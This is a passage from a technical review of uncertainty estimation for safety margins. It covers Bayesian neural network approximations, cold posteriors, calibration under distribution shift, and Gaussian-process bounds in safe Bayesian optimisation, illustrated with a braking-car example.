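| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

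With either approximation, choosing by uncertainty was several times worse than choosing at random. The exact version of the model did very well, so the prior was fine here and the approximation caused the failure.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, for linear models, mean-field inference overestimates the variance, on average, for inputs distributed like the training data. It must then underestimate the variance in other directions to compensate. Researchers had long described the method as simply overconfident. In the two-sensor example, it gives a variance of 0.18 for both inputs. The resulting standard deviation of 0.43 is a third too large when the wheels grip on dry road and less than half the correct value when they lock on ice. The error grows with the number of weights. In an extreme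 case where all data lie along one line, the variance on familiar inputs stays at its prior value as the number of weights goes to infinity.

### Exact averaging under shifted inputs

Bayesian neural networks can do badly on corrupted data even when the sampling is nearly exact. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021), in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, came as close as anyone had to exact sampling for a modern network. They ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised processors to draw 720 settings of the weights of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, which took as much computing as 60 million ordinary training passes over the data. On ordinary test images, the averaged prediction beat single networks and ensembles of 50. But when they corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as noise and blur, at five strengths, the near-exact average was the worst method they compared,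 and at high strengths a single ordinary network beat it. Its accuracy on the most strongly pixelated images was 44%, against 69% for a single network.

A second paper from the same year, *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021), explained why, using handwritten digits as an example. The corner pixels are black, with a value of zero, in every training image, so the weights attached to them never affect a training prediction and their posterior equals their prior. If noise lights up the corners of a test image, the network multiplies the new pixel values by weights drawn at random from the prior. Ordinary training avoids this because its penalty on large weights pushes unused weights to zero. The same problem arises for Bayesian networks when training inputs have any fixed linear relation, such as two speed readings that always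 agree.

In a linear model, these random weights average out, so they widen the spread of the predictions without changing the mean. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of its input and zero, so only the positive draws add to its output. If a corner pixel of brightness 1 has a weight with a standard normal distribution, and the unit receives no other input, its average output is about 0.4. Ordinary training would give 0. Thousands of such shifts distort the mean prediction.

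This also explains why cruder methods can do better. Ensembles, dropout and several other approximations start from ordinary training or stay close to it, so their unused weights are small. Sørensen and colleagues found in 2026 that averaging mostly improved accuracy and calibration on shifted recordings. Seven of their nine methods started from a trained network and none sampled exactly, which fits this explanation.

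But small weights are only safe if the unused inputs are irrelevant. Corner pixels are, but in the car example the difference between the two speed readings indicates a skid. A method that sets the weight on this difference to zero makes the same prediction whether the car is skidding or gripping, and five ensemble members trained with the same penalty would agree on that prediction. The exact posterior keeps a standard deviation of 1 on that weight, which is the uncertainty the safety margin needs to include. Both image studies evaluated predictions rather than safety margins, so they don't show whether the exact posterior would be better for a safety system.

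Proposed fixes for distribution shift differ in whether they lower or raise uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose a prior with low variance in directions where the training inputs do not vary. With this prior, the sampled networks roughly matched deep ensembles on shifted images, but still did worse than a single network on images with altered contrast. In the car, it would remove the warning that an input is unfamiliar. Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, propose a prior that depends on the new inputs as well as the training inputs and raises uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. They report much better uncertainty estimates under shift, and their prior seems the better default for a safety margin.

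### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, found that the exact posterior can also predict poorly on familiar data. They tested an image classifier and a network that classifies film reviews, and in both the exact posterior predicted worse than a single ordinary network. They then raised the posterior to the power 1/T, where T is called the temperature. T = 1 gives the exact posterior, while T = 0.1 counts every training example ten times, which makes the distribution much narrower. Temperatures well below 1 gave better predictions for both networks, and for the image classifier even T = 0.0001 beat the exact posterior.

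They looked for the cause in the sampling, the prior and the likelihood. Their sampler passed its diagnostic checks, and T = 1 was best on artificial data drawn from the prior, as theory predicts. The prior looked bad because image classifiers drawn at random from it assigned nearly all pictures to the same few classes, and changing its variance did not help. They thought the likelihood was a less probable cause because it works well in ordinary training.

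Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues disputed this a year later. They traced most of the effect to data augmentation, which means training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each image. When they turned it off, the effect disappeared, and on the film reviews T = 1 gave the best accuracy and log score. But augmentation cannot explain the two groups' different results on the reviews, because Wenzel and colleagues did not use it there. The two groups also used different samplers and prior variances (1 and 1/40).

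Recent work has identified more causes of the cold posterior effect but has not settled the question. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the effect as a reason to doubt both priors and inference, and cites a finding that it persists in some models without data augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports it in reinforcement learning, where agents with a Bayesian network scored higher at lower temperatures in simplified video games, across five temperatures and 50 random seeds. Odgers and colleagues produce the effect with a correct prior, a correct likelihood and no augmentation. Mean-field inference alone causes it there, because it gives too much variance on familiar inputs and a low temperature offsets the excess.

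The last result is the most worrying for a safety margin. In the linear model, temperature multiplies every variance by T, so an engineer can choose T to make the mean-field estimate correct on dry road. The standard deviations are then:

| Readings | Exact posterior | Mean-field, T = 1 | Mean-field, T = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree (wheels grip) | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| Disagree (wheels lock) | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

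The tuned model is perfect on every test lap, but its margin on ice is a third of the correct size. Odgers and colleagues saw the same pattern on public regression datasets, where the best temperature was below 1 for familiar inputs and higher, often above 1, for unfamiliar ones. Tuning the temperature on held-out data from the training distribution will therefore tend to shrink the margin where it is already too small.

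### A wrong likelihood

Good results in ordinary training are weak evidence that a likelihood gives the right uncertainty, because training uses only the position of the best weights, while the width of the posterior depends on how much each observation counts. Sørensen and colleagues, for instance, multiply the probabilities of successive four-second windows of a recording, which treats their labels as independent given the model and the signal. Robot data have the same structure. If the errors of 100 consecutive steps are so alike that they carry only as much information as 10 independent ones, a likelihood that counts all 100 gives a standard deviation about a third of the correct value. A temperature of 10 corrects this. Statisticians who study wrong models recommend temperatures above 1, as Wenzel and colleagues mention, although in deep learning temperatures below 1 improve scores.

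### Calibration on average over the prior

Exact Bayesian inference has a calibration guarantee. If we repeatedly draw a true function from the prior, generate data from it with the assumed noise, and compute a 95% interval from the posterior, the interval contains the truth 95% of the time. This rate is an average over the functions the prior generates, weighted by their prior probability. Wizgall and colleagues state that a model's posterior matches the distribution of functions that are really plausible only if inference is exact and the prior and likelihood are those of the process that produced the data. A later section discusses whether data can establish that these conditions hold.

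A correct calculation from a wrong prior can therefore be overconfident. Suppose the expected cost of a bend varies from road to road around 18 with a standard deviation of 6, but the engineers' prior has a standard deviation of 2. With β = 2 and no data, the bound is 22, and about 25% of bends exceed it, when the engineers expect 2%. Now the car drives one bend once, with a noise standard deviation of 3, and the cost is 24. Bayes' rule gives:

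| Prior standard deviation | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the engineers' prior) | 19.8 | 1.7 | 23.2 |
| 6 (the true variation) | 22.8 | 2.7 | 28.2 |

Neither row contains any approximation. With a budget of 25, the agent accepts the bend under the first prior and refuses it under the second. The narrow prior shrinks the margin and also pulls the mean towards 18. More data weaken the prior. After ten runs with an average cost of 24, the bounds are 24.6 and 25.7. But on a bend the car has never driven, or in the direction of input space that dry laps never explore, no amount of other data reduces the prior's influence.

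### Checking the prior by prediction

Bayesians reply that a bad prior should be replaced with a better one, and that other methods, such as ensembles, also depend on assumptions about unseen inputs. An explicit prior has the advantage that engineers can test it before training by drawing networks from it and looking at what they predict, which is how Wenzel and colleagues found that theirs was poor. In a similar case from Foong and colleagues, a network with four hidden layers of 50 units and a prior variance of 1 on every weight has outputs with a standard deviation of about 1,000 before it sees any data. That is far too large for data scaled to about 1. Dividing each layer's variance by its number of inputs fixes this. For the braking car, the engineers could draw stopping distances at 20 metres per second from the prior and check that 40 metres is among the plausible values.

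There is also evidence that the exact choice of prior matters little on familiar data. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues varied the prior's variance widely, and every value they tried beat ordinary training. On the film reviews, three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3% and 86.9%. They conclude that the network's architecture does more than the prior over weights to determine which functions are plausible. But their test data resembled the training data, where the observations outweigh the prior, so priors that score equally on it can still give very different margins on ice.

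The best check on a prior uses many related cases. Suppose the engineers measure the cost of 30 other bends. If a prior with a standard deviation of 2 were correct, they should expect fewer than one bend above the bound of 22, but in this example they would find seven or eight. They could then widen the prior before the car reaches the next bend. For a hazard never measured on any road, they have no related measurements, so the width of the prior remains their judgement.

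## How neural-network uncertainty behaves on shifted data

Training data do not determine how uncertain a model should be on unfamiliar inputs, so researchers have tested how accurate its uncertainty estimates are on such inputs. They train a model on data from one source, calibrate it on held-out data from the same source, and freeze it. They then run it on data that differ in a known way and compare its stated confidence with the outcomes, using scores such as interval coverage and expected calibration error (ECE). This comparison requires outcomes for the shifted data, which engineers preparing a first deployment do not have. The researchers also choose the shift in these tests, but an agent can cause one itself through its choice of policy, as a later section explains.

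### Changed inputs, changed relations and missing evidence

If a car learns to brake from test runs at up to 10 metres per second and then drives at 20, its inputs are new, although the physics of braking is the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The shift is fairly mild if the training data include a few fast runs, but the model has to extrapolate if they include none.

Worn tyres lengthen the stopping distance at every speed, but the speed and road readings look the same as before. Ensembles, Bayesian neural networks and Gaussian processes compute their uncertainty from these inputs alone, so they give the same margin on worn tyres as on new ones. Only new outcome data, such as braking runs on the worn tyres, can reveal the change.

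Evidence can also go missing, for instance when a friction sensor fails or a camera drops frames. Even the best possible prediction then gets worse, so confidence should fall. To test this, Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, asked Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, 300 multiple-choice questions about videos, first with up to 18 frames from each video and then with 6. The median stated confidence was 0.9 both times, and Ortiz concludes that confidence does not track how much evidence is available.

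Another of Ortiz's results weakens that conclusion. With a fixed confidence threshold, the system answered 63.7% of the questions with full evidence and 53.7% with six frames, and about 9% of its answers were wrong in both cases. Confidence therefore fell on enough questions to keep the error rate steady, even though median confidence did not change.

### Image classifiers

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on shifted data. They trained classifiers on images, news text and advertising clicks, then tested them on increasingly distorted data, such as blurred photographs. With every method, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion grew, and good calibration on clean test data usually did not mean good calibration on distorted data.

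This was clearest for temperature scaling, a popular post-training correction that divides a network's output scores by a constant T, chosen using held-out data, before turning them into probabilities. (This temperature is different from the one that sharpens a Bayesian posterior.) Temperature scaling worked well on clean and slightly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply as the distortion grew. On the advertising data, it gave less accurate probabilities under shift than no correction.

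Suppose a yes/no classifier gives a score of 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.9, and such predictions are right 90% of the time on clean images. The best temperature T, the constant that divides the score, is then 1, which changes nothing. If predictions with that score are right only 60% of the time on blurred images, T should be about 5.4 there. But that value would lower the stated probability on clean images to 0.6, where the classifier is right 90% of the time. No single T suits both kinds of image, and the engineers have only clean images when they choose it.

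Ensembles of ten networks degraded least on most tasks, and five members gave most of the benefit. Extra size does not explain this, because doubling the number of filters in a single network brought no improvement under stronger distortion. On handwritten digits, however, a mean-field Bayesian network held up best. Ovadia and colleagues found that method hard to get working on larger problems and warn that rankings on the digits do not reflect rankings elsewhere.

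Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes a system encounters in use. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner and tissue slides from laboratories with different staining methods. Ensembling again improved calibration under shift, as did starting from a foundation model (a large network already trained on a broad collection of images). Combining the two worked best.

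Calibrating each member before averaging gave better results on shifted data, while calibrating the finished ensemble gave better results on familiar data. This is probably because averaging calibrated members lowers the confidence wherever they disagree. The ensemble is then slightly underconfident on familiar images, which offsets some of its overconfidence when the images change.

Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the calibration data, about one for every ten ordinary images. This improved the calibration of single models under shift on all eight tasks, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse. On several tasks, better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on familiar data, so an engineer who compares methods only on familiar data may reject the one that would be better calibrated under shift.

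The failure can be much larger when images lose most of their information. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 fixed networks, most of them pre-trained on satellite images or ordinary photographs. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur to satellite and aerial images at five strengths. At the middle strength of cloud, average accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.34, and almost every model became overconfident.

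They tried three remedies:

- Temperature scaling, fitted on 400 clean images, left the error almost unchanged. For the networks pre-trained on satellite or aerial images, the ECE at the middle strength of cloud went from 0.400 to 0.403. For those pre-trained on ordinary photographs it went from 0.241 to 0.251.
- Ensembles of five classifiers helped somewhat at that strength, but not reliably at higher ones. For one network, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 at the middle strength and raised it by 0.027 at the highest. All five classifiers sat on the same frozen network, so they could not disagree about details that this network had already lost.
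- A Gaussian process as the output layer roughly halved the signed error, the average confidence minus the accuracy, under heavy cloud. It also tripled the ECE on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108.

The networks' ranking by calibration on clean data was a poor guide to their ranking under cloud. The rank correlation was 0.07, compared with 0.39 for accuracy. Withholding the least confident tenth of predictions normally raises accuracy, but it barely helped under severe cloud or noise because many of the errors were made with high confidence. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the large networks themselves, so full retraining might give better results.

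### Prediction intervals

A cost is a number, so tests of numerical predictions are closer to the safety problem than tests of class labels. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön trained networks to predict a number from a small image, such as the count of cells in a microscope picture (*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, 2023). They adjusted each method's 90% intervals to contain the true value for exactly 90% of the validation images, then measured how often the intervals contained it for test images.

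Without a shift, coverage stayed very close to 90% for all five basic methods. When the training images showed 50 to 150 cells and the test images 1 to 200, coverage dropped to about 59% for an ensemble of five networks that each predict a mean and a noise variance. If the test counts are spread evenly, about half of them lie outside the training range. With 90% coverage inside that range, coverage outside it would be only about 28%. Coverage also fell step by step across a series of datasets with progressively wider gaps between training and test data.

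None of these methods reached 90% coverage on any of the six real-world datasets. Coverage was 82% to 89% on the two mildest shifts, one of which was to satellite images of African countries absent from the training data. It was 60% to 80% for the volume of a heart chamber measured at a different point in the heartbeat, and 55% to 70% for most methods on tissue slides from another hospital. Ensembles did best overall. The conformal methods also fell short, because their guarantee requires exchangeable data.

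Gustafsson and colleagues also let a model decline images whose internal features looked unlike those of the training images. On the synthetic cell pictures, this solved the problem by raising a single network's coverage from about 54% to 89%, but the model declined nearly half of the pictures. On the real heart images, the model declined 29% and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%.

Coverage can fall even further. *SteelAgent* (2026) reports that 90% intervals for the tensile strength of steel covered only about 38% of outcomes from a data source withheld entirely from training.

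*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) is the most useful comparison for safety margins. It evaluates 95% intervals from 12 methods on seven engineering datasets, at three levels of difficulty. At the first level, test data resemble the training data. At the second, the two overlap but in different proportions. At the third, the model must predict, for example, the strength of concrete older than any specimen in the training data, or a power plant's output on days hotter than any it trained on. The table gives average coverage for six of the methods.

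| Method | Familiar data | Partial overlap | Partial overlap, worst subgroup | Hard shift | Widening needed under hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble (5 networks) | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | × 2.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | × 2.1 |
| Mean-field Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | × 2.7 |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | × 1.9 |
| Conformal prediction, fixed width | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | × 3.0 |
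| Conformal prediction scaled by a Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | × 1.7 |

The last column gives a rough estimate of the factor by which the intervals would have to widen to cover 95% again, assuming that errors are normal and centred on zero. The true factor is larger where predictions are wrong in one direction, as in the braking example.

These averages combine very different results. When the models had to extrapolate, coverage ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the method and dataset. The typical prediction error grew by a factor of 1.4 on the power plant dataset and 70 on the yacht hull resistance dataset, and coverage fell most where the error grew most. Ensembles had no clear advantage. Lawal and colleagues found no systematic difference between the methods' interval scores under hard shift, but their test used only seven datasets and could have missed a moderate difference.

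In two of the hard shifts, as with the worn tyres, it was mainly the relation between inputs and outcomes that changed. In one, the researchers calibrated a cheap air-quality sensor against a reference instrument on data from before December, then used it through the winter. On any single input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range. Even so, in one run the deep ensemble covered only 77% to 84% of outcomes each month from December to March, compared with at least 93% on held-out data from before the winter. Average coverage across methods was higher on these two datasets (81%) than on the five that required extrapolation (46%), but the changed relation was harder to notice from the inputs.

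Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's intervals still tended to be wider where its errors were larger (median rank correlation 0.65), but they did not widen enough. A larger multiplier on the interval widths could correct much of this, but Lawal and colleagues did not test whether one fitted on the training source would work. Results from Gustafsson and colleagues, who adjusted their intervals on validation data, suggest that it often would not.

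### When the spread rises too much or not at all

When data shifts, an ensemble's spread can also grow far larger than its error. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, compared ordinary deep ensembles with BatchEnsemble, a version that uses fewer computing resources and whose members share most of their weights. They created a shift by moving the most extreme 2.5% of values of two input features from the training data to the test data. The table shows the average epistemic variance on two datasets.

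| Method | California, familiar | California, shifted | Diabetes, familiar | Diabetes, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.386 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.073 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.176 | 0.027 | 0.029 |

On the California data, the root mean squared error of both kinds of ensemble rose from about 0.1 to 0.18. The epistemic standard deviation (the square root of the variance) was about 0.62 for the deep ensemble, more than three times the error, and 0.27 for BatchEnsemble. Dropout's standard deviation of 0.42 was smaller than its error of about 0.54. On the Diabetes data the estimates hardly changed. That may have been right, since the different methods' errors remained similar to one another and the shift seems to have done little harm. The unchanged estimate alone could not show that the shift was harmless, because it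 would look the same if every ensemble member had made the same mistake.

### Consequences for a safety margin

Uncertainty estimates often rise on shifted data, which makes them better than a fixed margin, but they can rise too little or too much. In the first worked example, the agent accepted an action at a standard deviation of 2 but should refuse any action above 3.5. Under hard shift, the ensemble's estimates were too small by an average factor of 2.3. Correcting the 2 by that factor gives 4.6, so the agent should have refused. If the estimate is instead three times too large, as the deep ensemble's was on the California data, the agent will refuse many actions that fit the budget. The intervals in these benchmarks also include noise, but only the epistemic part belongs in the margin. Where the noise estimate is right, the epistemic part must be too small by a factor of more than 2.3.

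Improvement on unshifted data is a weak guide to improvement on shifted data. Lawal and colleagues tuned each method on held-out data from the training source and checked whether the improvement carried over to the test data. The rank correlation between the two improvements was 0.40 with partial overlap and 0.04 under hard shift. Tuning sometimes did harm. The kernel it selected for the conformal Gaussian process cut coverage from 100% to 54% on a ship-engine dataset, though it raised coverage from 25% to 72% on a building-heating dataset.

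Choosing a method known to hold up relatively well, such as an ensemble built on a foundation model, still makes reliable uncertainty estimates more likely, but it doesn't determine how large the safety margin should be. For the margin, Lawal and colleagues recommend using known physical constraints, taking a few measurements in the new conditions, or declining to predict. Of these, only the measurements would also reveal worn tyres. A few braking runs after each change of tyres or season would show how far the errors exceed the spread, at least at speeds where a test run is safe.

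## Gaussian processes with a wrong kernel or wrong hyperparameters

A Gaussian process avoids two weaknesses of Bayesian neural networks. Its posterior has an exact formula, so no approximation distorts it, and a theorem relates its standard deviation, scaled by a factor β, to the true error at every input at once. The theorem holds only if β is large enough and the kernel and its hyperparameters suit the true function. Hyperparameters are adjustable numbers such as the length scale, which sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Engineers often choose these numbers by habit or fit them to the data, and either way the safety margin can be too small.

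### The posterior mean and variance

A Gaussian process treats the unknown function f as a random draw whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. A popular choice is the squared-exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²),

where r is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length scale. Suppose engineers measure f at inputs x₁ to xₙ and obtain the noisy values y. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at a new input x are

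μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x).

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between every pair of measured inputs, k(x) is the vector of kernel values between x and each measured input, λ is the assumed noise variance, and I is the identity matrix. The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value, k(x, x), minus the reduction due to the data.

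The measured values y appear only in the first formula, so with fixed hyperparameters the standard deviation depends on where the engineers measured and not on what they found. One algorithm in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Bogunovic and Krause, 2021) uses this to choose a whole batch of inputs before it receives any result.

The posterior variance does not depend on the measured values, which is a weakness when the kernel is wrong. With a single noise-free measurement y and a prior variance of 1, the posterior mean is μ = ρy and the posterior variance is σ² = 1 − ρ², where ρ is the kernel value between the measured input and the input being predicted. If y is 5, five prior standard deviations from the prior mean, the measurement is strong evidence against the model, but σ is the same as it would be if y were 0.5.

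### What the scaling factor costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound |f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x) holds everywhere if f has an RKHS norm of at most B and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. The formula for β in the first section contains the information term γ, which is hard to calculate and makes the margin wide. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced γ with a quantity that engineers can compute from the data they have. For λ of at most 1, the version in Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, is

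β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

The first term accounts for the complexity of the function. If f is a weighted sum of kernel bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), its squared norm is Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. A function that changes quickly relative to the length scale has a larger norm. For example, any function that equals 1 at one input and −1 one unit away has a norm of at least about 2.3 when ℓ = 1 and about 6.1 when ℓ = 3. A limit B that is right for one length scale can therefore be wrong for another.

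The second term accounts for noise. It grows with each measurement, but by less when earlier measurements nearby had already reduced the model's uncertainty at that input. The table gives β for R = 0.1, λ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01.

| Measurements so far | β with B = 2 | β with B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 13.0 |
| Ten at the same input | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Ten at inputs far apart | 9.4 | 17.4 |

Raising the confidence by cutting δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 adds only 0.6 to the numbers in the last row. The limit B usually widens the margin more, because no amount of data reduces B. It has little effect near the data, where σ is small, but it keeps the margin wide everywhere else. The next section discusses whether anyone can know B for a real system.

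When B is known and the kernel is right, the bound works well. In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 artificial functions and drew 10,000 sets of 50 noisy measurements from each. The formula gave β between 4.2 and 4.9 for the squared-exponential kernel, depending on δ, and every function stayed inside its bounds for every set of measurements. Noise with heavier tails needs a different formula, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for it.

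### SafeOpt

Bayesian optimisation is the search for the best input of an unknown function with the help of a Gaussian process. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed a version called SafeOpt for cases where a bad trial could do harm. One of their applications was therapeutic stimulation of the spinal cord. Every setting the algorithm tries must perform at or above a threshold h, which is the same as keeping a cost below a budget with the signs reversed. SafeOpt works as follows:

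1. The engineers supply at least one setting that they know is safe.
2. The algorithm fits a Gaussian process and computes the lower bound μ − βσ and the upper bound μ + βσ for every setting.
3. It adds a setting to the safe set if some setting already in the set has a lower bound of at least h + L × distance. L is the Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast performance can change.
4. Within the safe set, it marks the settings that could still be the best and those whose results could certify new settings.
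5. It tests the marked setting with the widest interval, adds the result to the data and returns to step 2.

Suppose h = 0 and L = 2, and a safe setting has a predicted performance of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 2, its lower bound is 1, which certifies every setting within a distance of 0.5. With β = 4, the lower bound is 0, which certifies no other setting. β therefore affects which settings the algorithm can try next.

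An error in the bound also lasts, because SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set and at each step keeps only the overlap of the new interval with all earlier ones. If one early interval excludes the true value, later measurements cannot widen it. Some versions popular in robotics leave out the Lipschitz constant and rely on the Gaussian process alone.

### Scaling factors set by habit

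Fiedler and colleagues reported in 2024 that, to their knowledge, every implementation of SafeOpt had replaced the formula for β with a rule of thumb. Different research groups set β to 2, 3 or 4. The practice continues in *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026), which cites two earlier papers to argue that a fixed β is sufficient.

To test β = 2, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 data sets from each, with 100 noisy measurements per set. They gave the Gaussian process the correct kernel and length scale. On average, the function left its bounds at one or more points in 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets, with a standard deviation between functions of 3,882. A standard deviation that large implies that the bounds held in nearly all data sets for some functions and failed in most for others.

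This is partly because the measurements came from inputs between 0 and 1, but the researchers checked the bound from −2 to 2. Far from the measurements, the prediction is close to 0 and the standard deviation is close to 1, so a bound with β = 2 fails for any function that goes above 2 or below −2 there. A norm of 10 allows values up to 10. The experiment therefore mostly tests extrapolation, which an agent does when it explores.

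They then ran SafeOpt on the 100 functions, 10,000 times each. They also ran it with the formula for β at δ = 0.01, using the correct limit of B = 10 and two wrong values. The last row of the table shows LoSBO, their own alternative, which does not use the Gaussian process to decide what is safe. Final performance is 0% for a setting at the safety threshold and 100% for the best possible setting.

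| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.9% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.2% | 89% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 10 | 0% | 0% | 30.4% | 82% |
| SafeOpt, formula with B = 20 | 0% | 0% | 68.3% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 91% |

With β = 2, SafeOpt made unsafe choices in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on the worst function, though the average over all functions was about 4%. The theorem bounds the failure rate at 1% for each function separately, so the worst case is the right comparison. In the second row, with B = 2.5, the average is below 1%, but the failure rate on one function is 13 times the limit.

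The correct β removed every failure, but in 30% of runs the bounds were so wide that SafeOpt could not certify any new setting. Such wide bounds are the main reason engineers use smaller values. Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that SafeOpt with a fixed β has worked on real robots, but they object that a user who finds a good β by trial and error has already run the unsafe trials that the algorithm was supposed to prevent.

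### A wrong length scale

In these experiments, the Gaussian process had the right length scale. A wrong length scale changes the standard deviation itself. For example, suppose a Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel and a prior variance of 1 has one noise-free measurement. At an input one unit from that measurement, a length scale of ℓ = 1 gives a kernel value of exp(−1/2) = 0.61 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.61²) = 0.80. With ℓ = 3, the kernel value is 0.95 and the standard deviation is 0.32.

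Suppose the prior mean of a cost is 18 with a standard deviation of 7.5, and one test run measured a cost of exactly 18. For an action one unit away, the predicted cost is 18 whether the length scale ℓ is 1 or 3. With β = 2, the upper bound is 29.9 for ℓ = 1 and 22.9 for ℓ = 3, so an agent with a budget of 25 refuses the action if ℓ = 1 and accepts it if ℓ = 3. A single measurement contains no information about how fast the cost changes, so the data favour neither length scale.

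When the true length scale is 1, assuming one that is too short has very different results from assuming one that is too long. The table shows the share of true values that lie within two standard deviations of the prediction, averaged over functions drawn from the correct process.

| Length scale in the model | Standard deviation | True values within 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 96% |
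| 1 (correct) | 0.80 | 95% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 55% |

The model with the short length scale keeps its coverage with a margin a quarter wider than necessary, while the one with the long length scale misses almost half of the true values.

In 2021, Fiedler and colleagues used RKHS norms to explain why the bound remains valid when the kernel's length scale is too short. A kernel with a short length scale can represent every function that one with a longer length scale can, as well as many rougher ones, so the true function still belongs to the class that the theorem covers. But σ is larger away from the data, so SafeOpt's safe set grows slowly or not at all.

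They state that the bound then needs no change. This is slightly too generous, because a function's norm can rise when the length scale falls. A single bump with ℓ = 3 and a norm of 1 under its own kernel has a norm of about 1.5 under a kernel with ℓ = 1. In six dimensions, the corresponding norm is about 10. A short length scale is the safer error only if B is large enough for the kernel the engineers use.

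When the length scale is too long, there may be no suitable B. A bump with a length scale of 0.2 has an infinite norm under a kernel with ℓ = 0.5, so the theorem does not apply to it. When Fiedler and colleagues used a length scale of 0.2 in the model and the true value was 0.5, all 50 functions stayed within their bounds in every repetition. When they swapped the two values, the bound failed more often than δ allows for 2 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001. The long length scale also lowered β (3.88 instead of 4.20 at δ = 0.1), so both factors in the margin shrank.

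These failures appeared only when the researchers built the test functions from a particular set of basis functions. When they used the more common method of adding up random kernel bumps, no test function produced failures too often. A simulation study can therefore miss this problem if its test functions are too easy.

The 2024 experiments repeated the test with SafeOpt, using the formula for β and a length scale four times too long. Fiedler and colleagues report unsafe choices in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's failure rate can't be lower than the average, but both are far above the 1% limit. A length scale five times too short instead reduced performance, and by more than the long one did. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to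 performance, which suggests the length scale deserves more attention than the choice between standard kernels.

### Length scales fitted to data

Engineers rarely know the length scale, so they usually choose the value that makes the measurements most probable. They maximise the log marginal likelihood,

ln p(y) = −½ yᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y − ½ ln det(K + λI) − (n/2) ln 2π.

The first term rewards a good fit. The second penalises flexibility, because a Gaussian process with a short length scale spreads its probability over many possible functions. Once ℓ has been fitted, the standard deviation depends on the measured values through ℓ.

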